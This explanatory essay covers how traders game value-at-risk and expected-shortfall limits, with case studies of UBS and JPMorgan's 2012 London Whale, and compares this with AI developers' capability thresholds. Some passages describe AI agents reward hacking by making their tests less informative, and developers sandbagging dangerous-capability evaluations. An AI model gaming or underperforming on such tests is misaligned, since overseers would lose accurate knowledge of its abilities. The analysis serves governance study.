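# How traders game risk limits, and whether numerical AI capability thresholds invite the same

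## What are a trading risk limit and an AI capability threshold, and what does it mean to game one?

A trading risk limit is a cap, usually stated as a number, on the risk that a trader or group of traders may take without special permission. An AI capability threshold is a level of ability, such as skill at helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards or halt. Most of these thresholds are described in words, though some are numbers. In both settings, a measurement determines whether somebody must give up something profitable, and the people who would lose out can often influence that measurement. Gaming a limit or threshold means improving the measured result without reducing the risk it is meant to track. Banks have long had this problem, and it drew wide attention after JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012. AI thresholds date only from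 2023, so they have a much shorter track record.

### Value-at-risk and the limits built on it

The usual number in a trading limit is value-at-risk, or VaR. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the trading-risk standard of the international body of bank supervisors, defines VaR as the worst expected loss on a portfolio from market movements, over a stated period and at a stated confidence level. "Worst" is slightly misleading, because worse losses can happen. If *L* is the loss over the period and α the confidence level,

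$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha} = \min\{\,x : P(L > x) \le 1-\alpha\,\}$$

In words, VaR is the smallest amount *x* for which the chance of losing more than *x* is no greater than 1 − α.

If a desk, meaning a group of traders with a common strategy, has a one-day 99% VaR of $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on about one day in 100, or two or three days in a trading year of about 250. Those days could cost $1.1 million each or $100 million each, and the VaR would be $1 million either way. In *How to make a million*, the mathematician Armstrong gives the extreme case of a trader who loses $100 million 1% of the time and otherwise at least breaks even. That trader can have a 95% VaR of zero. Expected shortfall (ES) partly addresses this problem by averaging the losses beyond the VaR. If the desk loses an average of $3 million on the days when its losses exceed the VaR, its 99% ES is $3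 million. The Basel Committee now bases its capital rules for banks' own models on ES and still uses VaR to check those models against results.

Computing VaR involves choices. JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis* for 2025 describes one common method, historical simulation. The bank takes the market moves of the previous 12 months, calculates how each would affect the value of its positions, and derives VaR from the worst results. Where a product has no daily price history, the bank substitutes a proxy series. Its firm-wide VaR, at roughly 95% confidence over one day, averaged $40 million in 2025 and ranged from $25 million to $136 million.

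The limit is the highest VaR the desk is allowed. If the limit is $1.2 million, the desk with a VaR of $1 million complies. If it doubles every position, its VaR rises to $2 million and it breaches the limit, whether or not it loses money. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is a "backtesting exception", which is evidence about the model's accuracy rather than a breach of the limit. JPMorgan Chase had 12 exceptions in 259 days in 2025, while a correct 95% model would produce about 13.

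Supervisors try to stop traders from influencing either number. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to have a risk control unit, independent of the trading business, that runs the risk system and reports daily on how exposures compare with limits. A different unit must validate the models at least once a year. The bank also needs its supervisor's approval before it significantly changes a model that determines its capital, though it may use a different model for day-to-day limits. The Committee's *Definition of trading desk* requires senior management to review each desk's limits at least once a year.

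The separation is incomplete. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has had guidelines for large banks since 2014. The OCC (2023) expects revenue-earning units to write policies that include their own risk limits, provided that the combined limits fit within a risk appetite statement that the board or its risk committee approves.

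The OCC wants a bank to respond to a breach in a fixed sequence: identify it, grade its severity, tell the right people (up to the board and the OCC itself, depending on severity), explain in writing how the bank has resolved it or will, and impose consequences that grow with the size and frequency of breaches. *OCC OKs Heightened Standards For Large Insured National Banks* (Mendez, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the OCC approved a proposal to raise the size at which a bank comes under these guidelines from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. The right people can also lawfully raise a limit. At JPMorgan Chase, risk managers consult senior staff after a breach, and the bank may then cut the position or temporarily raise the limit, for example to make room for client business.

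### Frontier safety frameworks and their triggers

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early ones in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body both belong to. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the time METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set out conditions for halting development.

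If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the developer must protect it better and judge whether the protection is good enough for release or further training. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Such frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

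The developer typically sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Four kinds of trigger are in use or under discussion, and each requires measuring something different. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three of them in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

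A capability threshold is defined by what an AI model can do. Capability is only a proxy for danger, since harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself, but testers can examine capability directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore want capability thresholds to be the main trigger for safeguards.

A risk threshold refers to harm itself, as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have these: American aviation rules hold that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI misuse, Anterola and colleagues express the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

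$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. With 1,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $10 million of damage each time, expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raised the success rate to 2% would add another $100 million, and a risk threshold would cap that addition. In principle this is the quantity society cares about. In practice the inputs are weak; for biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

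A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Training compute is easy to count and forecast, but of these quantities it is the least directly connected to actual harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

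The remaining kind is a required score for safeguards or behaviour. For example, a developer might promise not to sell a model until it refuses at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests. A developer that wants to avoid new duties would like its model to score high on a test like this but low on a test of dangerous ability, so it could have reason to train for the first test and to run the second half-heartedly.

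Company labels do not match these distinctions neatly. Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels", but the cyberattack level in its 2025 framework depended on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold. OpenAI's equivalent described only abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. A few policies, including xAI's and Magic's, rely heavily on benchmark scores.

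### Goodhart's law

The general worry about all such numbers comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the growth of the money supply, because it had moved in step with spending and prices. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, discussed this approach in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference described in Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. He joked in the paper that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

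Goodhart had some evidence for his law. In his own account, excerpted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway. But he noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

People now use the law more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply it to any metric that people push so far that improving it further does no good or does harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to regulated companies, which work on a metric and neglect the outcome it stands for once the metric becomes a compliance target. In Goodhart's original version, savers and banks that had never heard of a monetary target could break the statistical relationship it relied on simply by responding to new conditions.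 Gaming is narrower because it requires someone to know about the number and act on it.

### Three routes around a limit

Any limit has the form

$$m(x) \le K$$

where *x* is what the trader or developer actually does, *m* is the measure and *K* the ceiling. (For a required safeguard score the sign turns round.) Someone who wants to keep the risk and still escape the consequences can work on each of the three.

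1. Move the risk to where the measure does not reach. The trader changes *x* so that *m* stays low while the danger stays the same or grows. The Basel Committee's trading-risk standard warns supervisors about banks that shrink their positions for the reporting date, or book them so that they escape measurement. A developer could do something comparable by adding tools or further training after the capability test.
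2. Change the measure. The position stays as it is and *m* gives a smaller answer, because the bank has adopted a new model, a different stretch of price history or a more flattering proxy. For an AI developer this might mean a new benchmark, or less effort at drawing out what the model can do.
3. Raise, reinterpret or ignore the limit. The number is accurate and unwelcome, so somebody lifts *K*, finds a reading of the rule under which the case does not count, or carries on regardless.

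Blocking one of these routes tends to send people to another. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that an estimated risk was acceptable. Fixing a threshold in advance blocks this third route, but it gives the company more reason to take the second and produce a low estimate.

Baselines complicate the third route because many frameworks count only the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each release adds too little risk to cross the threshold while the total keeps rising. This can happen even if no company changes its threshold.

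*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a parallel problem with AI agents that exploit the tests used to train them. It distinguishes an agent that shifts its effort toward whatever a fixed test covers from one that makes the test itself less informative, for instance by producing work too hard to assess. A broader test helps against the first kind, but the paper conjectures that it may fail against the second, because a capable agent can degrade the test faster than anyone improves it. The paper is about software, but it is plausible that in firms, too, wider coverage does little against somebody who controls how the measuring works.

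### Telling gaming from honest correction

Measures are often wrong, and a bank that never changed its risk model would be managing risk badly. From outside, honest error, justified correction and gaming can look alike. It is honest error when a risk manager picks a proxy that happens to understate losses, or a tester fails to bring out an AI model's full ability. It is justified correction when a firm fixes a measure that overstated the risk, even though the number falls. It is gaming when someone changes the measure because the number would have restricted what they could do.

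JPMorgan Chase publicly disclosed the date, reason and size of a correction to one of its VaR models. In April 2025 it refined the model's proxy series to better reflect the risk of certain loan positions. This lowered measured risk, as a change made by the second route would. If the bank had used the new series throughout, average VaR would have been $1 million lower in 2025, when it averaged $40 million, and $2 million lower in 2024, when it averaged $47 million. The disclosure lets outsiders see that the effect was small, though it does not prove a motive.

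Under one Basel Committee rule, a bank may assign a trader to several desks for sound business reasons, but not solely to improve its chances in the model tests. Sole purpose is hard to prove, because almost any change has some respectable reason behind it. Investigators do better to look at the circumstances of the change, and three matter most.

The first thing to check is timing, because a new risk model that arrives in the week a desk nears its limit deserves more suspicion than one that arrives on schedule. But timing alone can mislead. People rarely look hard at a measure until it constrains them, so honest corrections will cluster near breaches too. It also helps to ask whether the firm has been as quick to fix errors that understated its risk.

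It also matters who asked for the change. A request from the validation unit means something different from a request by the trader whose position is over the limit, even if the trader knows the product best and turns out to be right.

The most telling evidence is what happened to the risk afterwards. If the number fell and the desk then used the extra room under the limit to build a larger position, the change at least allowed it to take more risk. A firm that had truly overstated its risk could defend the same step, so the check has to come from some other measure, such as a stress test or the size of the positions. Backtesting is of limited help, because a model that understates risk can pass for a good one for a long time. At the 99% level, even a correct model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in a 250-day year, and by chance it will produce five or more in about one year out of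 nine.

AI developers do not have even a daily profit and loss figure to check a capability threshold against, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk estimates in the field are mostly qualitative. The same three questions apply: whether the test or the threshold changed just before a release, whether the product team or the safety team wanted the change, and whether the model was then released with weaker safeguards than the old rule required. Answering them requires dated test plans and results under both the old and new methods, and companies keep most of those documents internal.

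## How can a trader stay within a VaR limit and still take more risk?

The simplest way is to hold a position that loses a lot of money, but on fewer than one day in 100. Such a loss does not affect a 99% VaR, whatever its size, so the trader does not need to change the bank's risk model or ask anyone to raise the limit. Taking such positions is called tail-risk stuffing.

### A position with no VaR

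Suppose a position loses $9.9 million on 0.8% of days and earns $0.1 million on the rest. Because it loses money on less than 1% of days, its 99% VaR is minus $0.1 million, which is a gain.

Expected shortfall (ES) gives a very different answer. The worst 1% of days consists of the 0.8% on which the position loses $9.9 million and another 0.2% on which it earns its usual $0.1 million. In millions of dollars,

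$$\mathrm{ES}_{99\%} = \frac{0.8\% \times 9.9 \;-\; 0.2\% \times 0.1}{1\%} = 7.9$$

If the trader makes the position ten times as large, the bad day costs $99 million and ES rises to $79 million. But VaR moves the other way, to a gain of $1 million, so no VaR limit, however tight, caps the size of this position.

The position even makes money on average, about $20,000 a day. A trader whose bonus depends on annual profit may find it more attractive than that average suggests, because in about one year out of seven the loss never occurs and the desk reports a profit of $25 million with no measured risk. Backtesting would not expose the trader either, because the position loses money on two days in an average year, slightly fewer than the exceptions expected from a correct 99% model. Each bad day counts as one exception whether it costs $9.9 million or $99 million.

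A bank may notice the problem when it adds its desks together. Suppose two desks hold independent positions of this kind. Each has a VaR of no loss and passes its own limit. But the chance that at least one of them loses on a given day is 1 − 0.992², or 1.6%, which is above the 1% cutoff. On a day when exactly one loses, the bank is down $9.9 million on one desk and up $0.1 million on the other, so the combined VaR is $9.8 million. Combined ES is about $9.9 million, well below the two desks' separate total of $15.8 million, as it should be when a bank spreads its risk.

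If both desks instead bet on the same event, they lose $19.8 million together on 0.8% of days, and the combined VaR again shows no loss. The bank-wide figure therefore misses the risk when it is concentrated, even though it picks it up when it is spread out. The economist Jón Danielsson gives a starker example, due to Marco Avellaneda, in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001). A bond with a face value of $100 pays $2 or, with probability 1%, defaults and loses $100. An investor can buy 100 different bonds of this kind or 100 of the same bond. At 95% confidence, the diversified portfolio has a VaR of $106, the net loss from three defaults. The concentrated portfolio can lose $10,000, yet its VaR is a gain of $200.

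These examples depend on losses that are rare and sudden. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Financial Risk Forecasting*, note that for shares, exchange rates and commodities, a portfolio's VaR is usually no more than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. This tends not to hold for currencies pegged to another currency, electricity prices, low-grade bonds and options that pay out only after an extreme price move. A trader who wanted to hide risk from a VaR limit could use these assets.

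### Building the position out of options

Options let a trader produce such a pattern on purpose. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. If the strike is far below today's price, the option is "far out of the money" and will probably expire worthless. Much like a disaster insurer, the seller keeps the buyer's fee but has to pay out if the market collapses.

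The position above is the simplest case. A digital option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a trader sells one for $0.1 million, promising to pay $10 million if the market falls by more than a set amount in a day, which happens on 0.8% of days. The trader either earns $0.1 million or loses $9.9 million. The seller of an ordinary put loses more the further the price falls.

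Boyle, Hardy and Vorst (2005), in *Life after VaR*, show how a trader could try to make $1 million while staying within a VaR limit. In their example, a share has a 1% chance of ending the week below about $88.88. The trader buys a million call options (rights to buy the share) with a strike of $87 and sells a million with a strike of $88. Together these pay $1 million if the share ends at $88 or higher. The trader covers their cost by selling puts (rights to sell the share) with a strike of $87. The share has only a 0.3% chance of ending at or below $87, so the losses on the puts fall outside the 99% VaR. Each put sells for very little, so the trader has to sell a great many and could eventually lose many times the $1 million gain.

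In Danielsson's construction, a bank finds that its existing portfolio's VaR is too high. It buys protection against losses around the VaR level and sells protection against much larger ones. The slides have the bank sell a second put, which is easier to follow than the 2001 paper's version, where it sells a call to pay for the protection. The paper illustrates the effect without numbers.

Suppose a bank holds a portfolio with a VaR of $1 million, and its daily results follow a bell curve around zero. The bank buys a put that covers all losses beyond $0.9 million. To pay for it, the bank sells puts on losses beyond $1.1 million. Each put it sells is worth much less than the one it bought, so if options cost what they pay out on average, it must sell about four. On a day when the original portfolio would have lost $1 million, the bank now loses $0.9 million, which is its new VaR. But a $2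 million loss becomes $4.5 million, and a $3 million loss becomes $8.5 million.

Danielsson wrote in 2001 that a measure like ES would make this manoeuvre impossible. In this example ES does rise, but only from about $1.15 million to $1.19 million. Capital rules are now based on ES, but later theoretical work showed that a trader who can choose positions freely can get around an ES limit too.

The usual checks on VaR can encourage a bank to take more tail risk if it wants to understate its risk without being caught. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, studied the Basel test that puts a bank in a "green zone" if its losses exceed its reported 99% VaR on fewer than five days out of 250. They calculated that a bank whose portfolio has typical tails could understate VaR by at least 5% and still pass as often as an honest bank would. This margin grows as extreme losses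 become more common relative to ordinary ones, because VaR is then harder to estimate and the supervisor has less ground for objecting to a low figure.

Danielsson states the general problem as a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." His main evidence is about crowding rather than gaming. Before the Russian crisis of 1998, many institutions used similar models and limits. When volatility jumped, they breached those limits together and sold the same kinds of assets, which drove prices down further. The corollary therefore also covers firms that follow the rules in good faith. Taken literally, it is too strong, since JPMorgan Chase's VaR model produced almost exactly the expected number of exceptions in 2025.

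### What a VaR limit does to a cautious investor

A VaR limit can increase extreme losses even when nobody wants to evade it. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out what an ordinary, risk-averse investor would do under one. Their investor wants to maximise the expected utility of final wealth, utility being a number for how much an outcome is worth to somebody. The limit requires that

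$$P(W_T \ge F) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where *W*<sub>T</sub> is wealth at the end of the period, *F* is a floor and α is here the permitted chance of ending below it, say 1%.

Under the best strategy, the investor behaves much like somebody with no limit in good markets, and buys just enough protection against moderately bad markets to finish at the floor. The investor buys no protection against the worst markets, which make up exactly the permitted 1%. The limit does not require that protection, and it is the most expensive kind because everyone values money most when it is scarce.

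The investor pays for the protection in the middle group by accepting less wealth in the other two. Suppose the floor is $90 million, and without a limit the investor would have finished with $85 million in a poor market and $60 million in a crash. With the limit, the investor finishes with $90 million in the poor market and less than $60 million in the crash. Basak and Shapiro conclude that when a large loss comes, it is larger than it would have been without a VaR limit.

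They propose limiting the expected size of losses instead, which reduces losses in the worst markets in their model. But the investor in that model dislikes large losses and would avoid them to some degree even without a rule. A trader who cares less and less about each additional dollar of loss is harder to restrain.

### Why a limit on expected shortfall can fail too

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies such a trader. Under the paper's assumptions, neither a VaR limit nor an ES limit lowers the expected utility that the trader can attain.

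The theorem assumes that the trader has an S-shaped utility function. Each extra dollar gained adds a little less utility, as it does for most people. Each further loss also hurts less, so losing $20 million feels less than twice as bad as losing $10 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern in people's choices, but Armstrong and Brigo point out that it need not be irrational. A trader has limited liability: he can lose his job and reputation, but the bank or its creditors bear the rest. He therefore sees a loss of $100 million in much the same way as a loss of $1 billion.

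It also assumes a complete market, in which the trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on market prices, in any amount, without moving the price. Protection against ever rarer disasters must sell for an ever larger multiple of its average payout, as it does in the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices. Finally, it assumes the bank checks the limit only once, against the distribution of results at the end of the period.

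To see why the result follows, let the trader sell protection that costs *D*/ε with probability ε. The average payout is *D* however small ε becomes, because the loss grows as fast as its probability shrinks. ES is therefore also roughly constant, and the trader can choose *D* to fit the limit. But if the trader's displeasure at a large loss *x* is no more than *c* times *x*<sup>η</sup>, with η less than 1, then the expected displeasure is at most

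$$\varepsilon \cdot c\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\eta} = c\,D^{\eta}\,\varepsilon^{1-\eta}$$

which shrinks to zero as ε does. Meanwhile the fee for the protection rises, since buyers pay a growing multiple of *D*. The trader can spend the fee on a gain of any desired size, payable in nearly every outcome.

The table below shows three positions with the same ES and omits the trader's small everyday gains. The trader's displeasure is the probability of the loss times the square root of its size in millions of dollars. The last column shows the displeasure of a cautious risk manager, calculated with the square of the loss instead of the square root.

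| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 99% ES | Trader's expected displeasure | Manager's expected displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10 million | $5 million | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | $500 million | $5 million | 0.002 | 25 |
| 0.0001% | $50 billion | $5 million | 0.0002 | 2,500 |

The 99% VaR shows no loss in all three cases. The trader prefers the last position, which could destroy the bank. An ES limit, unlike a VaR limit, prevents the trader from simply scaling up the position in the first row, but it doesn't prevent the trader from exchanging that position for one with a rarer and larger loss.

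Nobody could sell $50 billion of protection from a single desk, because buyers would doubt that they would be paid. The limit alone does not restrain the trader, but features of real markets and banks do, and the theorem seems more useful for identifying those features than for forecasting what traders do.

One of those features is that real markets are incomplete, meaning many payoffs have no quoted price. Armstrong and Brigo (2020) extended their analysis to such markets in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*. They found that an ES limit fails against a trader with limited liability exactly when the market offers a portfolio that costs nothing, might make money and has an ES of zero or less. The trader can hold any multiple of such a portfolio, because scaling it up never makes its ES positive. The zero-VaR position described at the start of this section gets around a VaR limit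 in the same way.

Whether these portfolios exist in practice depends on which assets traders can buy and how the bank estimates probabilities. If all returns followed a bell curve, a portfolio could get around a 99% ES limit only if its expected return above the risk-free rate were more than 2.67 times its volatility (how much its returns vary). Armstrong and Brigo consider that unrealistic over a year or less. When they tested options on the S&P 500 share index, the answer varied a great deal with the probability model, and under some reasonable-looking models the limit failed even at very strict confidence levels. A risk manager would therefore have to know which model is right to know whether the limit has any effect.

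### Two replies to the theorem

Banks usually check limits every day rather than once. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) asked in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* whether repeated checks make VaR and ES limits effective. In their model, the risk manager continuously recalculates the measure, assuming each time that the trader will hold the current position for a short period.

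A continuous limit does help if the trader can deal only in the underlying asset, such as a share. Without options, the trader has to imitate the digital payoff by buying and selling the share, which can require enormous positions when the price is close to the strike and little time is left. A continuous limit effectively caps the size of the position, so it rules out the imitation. This works as long as the asset's Sharpe ratio, its expected return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, stays below a certain value. For a one-day 99% VaR, the formula gives an annual ratio of about 37, far above that of any ordinary share.

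A limit that constrains the trader can still be too loose for the bank. In one numerical example, a risk-averse manager was worse off than with no trading when the ES limit exceeded about 130% of the trader's starting capital.

Frequent checking also changes Basak and Shapiro's conclusion about the cautious investor. Armstrong and colleagues cite 2008 work by Cuoco, He and Isaenko in which a VaR limit applied throughout the period reduced risk-taking instead of shifting it into the worst markets.

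If the trader can deal in options, however, the ES limit no longer gives this protection. The trader buys a derivative that is well within the limit today. If the market moves and the position comes close to the limit, the trader swaps it for a new derivative that is well within the limit and offers the same expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can do this with a finite number of swaps. Each check covers only the current position, so the trader keeps passing while the possible loss grows with each swap. The strategy still assumes that the trader can always sell at the model's price, which is doubtful in a falling market.

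The other reply is to replace VaR and ES with a limit on expected utility, using a concave function that makes large losses count more than in proportion to their size. The square in the last column of the table is an example. If a trader makes a loss ten times larger and ten times rarer, its expected square still rises tenfold, so the trader can't stay within the limit just by making larger losses proportionally rarer. Armstrong and Brigo show that such limits work in any realistic market of finitely many assets, even if the function is only slightly more severe than a straight line, unless the market contains a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no cost and no possible loss.

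A utility limit looks like the better answer in theory, and it deals with the trader's incentives directly. But the bank still has to estimate how likely a rare loss is. If its data suggest that the loss cannot happen, the limit will not stop a trader from taking that risk.

### UBS and the hedge that covered the first few per cent

The Swiss bank UBS had this problem in 2007. Its investment bank packaged American mortgage debt into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide a pool of debt into layers. Losses reach the top layer, called super senior, only after wiping out the layers below. Rating agencies gave the super senior layers their highest grade, AAA. These layers paid so little interest that UBS had trouble selling them, so it kept them and bought more from other banks. By the time the crisis began, it held about $50 billion of them.

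UBS insured much of this holding through what it called AMPS trades. The protection usually covered only losses up to 2% to 4% of the position's value, according to UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, which the blogger Felix Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The bank had concluded from past price movements that this would be enough to absorb any loss, and the desk "considered the position as fully hedged". If a $1 billion holding with 3% protection lost 40% of its value, the insurer would pay the first $30 million and UBS would bear the other $370 million.

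The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), found that UBS treated the super senior positions as "VaR neutral" and that its risk reports showed positions after subtracting hedges. A holding that the desk regarded as fully hedged therefore did not appear in the reports, even if the hedge covered losses on only the first 2% to 4% of its value. A limit on the face value of holdings might have caught the growth, but most business lines had none.

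The trade also had to be large to be worth doing, because each holding earned only a small margin over UBS's borrowing costs. But the investment bank could borrow internally on very favourable terms and book the return at once. It kept adding super senior positions in the second quarter of 2007. UBS eventually wrote down about $21.7 billion on them, roughly half of the $42.8 billion it wrote down in total up to mid-2008. Positions with AMPS protection had caused about 63% of the super senior losses by the end of 2007, according to the passages Salmon quotes.

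This resembles tail-risk stuffing in form, since it combined a small, steady income and no measured VaR with a very large loss in an event that the model treated as negligible. The motive is less clear. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took on incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses, or that risk controllers saw the danger and ignored it. It believed that the people involved trusted the hedges, and cited their continued buying in 2007 as evidence. The finding is not fully independent, because the inquiry drew partly on UBS's own investigation. A trader indifferent to extreme losses might also have kept buying. Still, on the public evidence, this was an honest error rather than gaming.

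The bank's incentives may still have favoured the error. Senior management wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals but repeatedly turned down its requests for higher risk limits. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, says that the CDO and mortgage-securities teams were both asking for higher limits in 2007. A business in that position has good reason to like a trade that uses almost none of its limit, and little reason to question why it uses so little.

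An ES limit would probably not have helped, because the probabilities were flawed as well as the measure. The Commission found that the bank's VaR models and stress tests all relied on overoptimistic assumptions, and that UBS had discarded harsher ones as unrealistic. A cap on the bank's total assets would not have depended on those assumptions. UBS's managers had discussed one since 2005, but a risk committee turned down a request for hard limits in March 2007. The bank introduced them in mid-2007, when it already held most of the positions.

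## What happened to the risk limits at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2012?

In the first four months of 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times while running a portfolio that eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The episode became known as the "London Whale", other traders' nickname for Bruno Iksil, who placed many of the trades from London.

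The evidence about motive is better here than in the UBS case, because investigators obtained emails and recorded phone calls from the weeks when staff decided how to respond to the limits. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff collected nearly 90,000 documents. The London traders who ran the portfolio declined to be interviewed, so the subcommittee inferred their intentions from what they wrote and said at the time.

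### The portfolio and the order to shrink it

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran a much riskier book called the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which traded credit default swaps. In a credit default swap, the buyer of protection pays a regular fee, and the seller promises compensation if a company defaults. The CIO mostly traded indices, which bundle swaps on about a hundred companies. Buying protection, or being "short", makes money when the companies look more likely to default, and selling it, or being "long", makes money when they look safer.

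The bank described the portfolio as a hedge whose short positions would gain if a recession damaged the bank's loans and bonds. The subcommittee doubted this, partly because the bank had never documented which assets the portfolio was hedging. In 2011 the portfolio's net notional size, meaning the value of the debt its swaps covered, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. The bank could lose only part of that amount. Late that year the CIO made about $400 million on a bet that paid off when the parent company of American Airlines went bankrupt.

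In December 2011, senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total of assets that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Closing positions would have reduced them but would have been expensive. In January the traders chose instead to keep most of their short positions and add long ones to offset them, expecting the capital calculation to count the two against each other. The fees from the new long positions would also help pay for the short ones.

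The plan made the portfolio larger and, according to the subcommittee, riskier. By the end of March its net size had reached $157 billion, and it was long overall, so in a recession it would now have lost money along with the bank's loans. Risk-weighted assets, which the plan was supposed to reduce, went up.

### How a new model halved VaR

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the bank as a whole had one of $125 million, both for one day at 95% confidence. In mid-January, the new trades took the CIO over its own limit and pushed the whole bank over the higher one for four days in a row.

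Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, first approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide VaR limit from $125 million to $140 million, which was due to expire on January 31. According to the request, the CIO had developed a better VaR model and expected it to reduce the office's VaR sharply. The increase was therefore meant to last only until the new model arrived.

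The bank's Model Review Group, which was supposed to check models independently, authorised the new model on January 30 and let the CIO apply it from January 27, the previous trading day. The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended both breaches, although nobody had sold anything to reduce it.

The CIO's limit stayed at $95 million. If the new model gave about half the old figure for any given portfolio, that limit now allowed as much risk as a limit of about $190 million would have under the old model. By changing the model, JPMorgan got nearly the same effect as doubling the limit, without having to justify an increase to senior management.

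The traders kept adding positions, including about $40 billion of long positions in March. The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On March 23, Ina Drew, who headed the CIO, ordered the traders to stop.

A JPMorgan management task force led by the senior executive Michael Cavanagh later investigated the model. It reported in January 2013 that the CIO analyst who developed the model had never built a VaR model before. He worked for the business side and had asked for more help than he got. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The Model Review Group knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but the CIO never did. The group also required only limited backtesting.

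One spreadsheet contained a plain arithmetical mistake. The model needed to know how much certain estimated rates, including default rates, changed from day to day in relative terms. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{(r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}})/2} \qquad \text{used: } \frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}}}$$

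The spreadsheet divided each change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved every result. For a rise from 2% to 2.2%, it gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and so lowered VaR. The new model also differed from the old in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

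### The other limits

The CIO used five measures to control its risk, including VaR, and the subcommittee found that the portfolio breached the limits on all five. A faulty VaR model can't explain why managers tolerated breaches of the other four limits.

The longest-running breach involved a measure called CS01. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe borrower, and CS01 is the amount a portfolio gains or loses if all spreads widen by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The CIO's CS01 limit was $5 million. The portfolio began exceeding it in January, and by mid-April exceeded it by more than 1,000%. The CIO's staff responded by criticising the measure. They preferred CSW10%, which estimates the loss if every spread widens by 10% of its current level.

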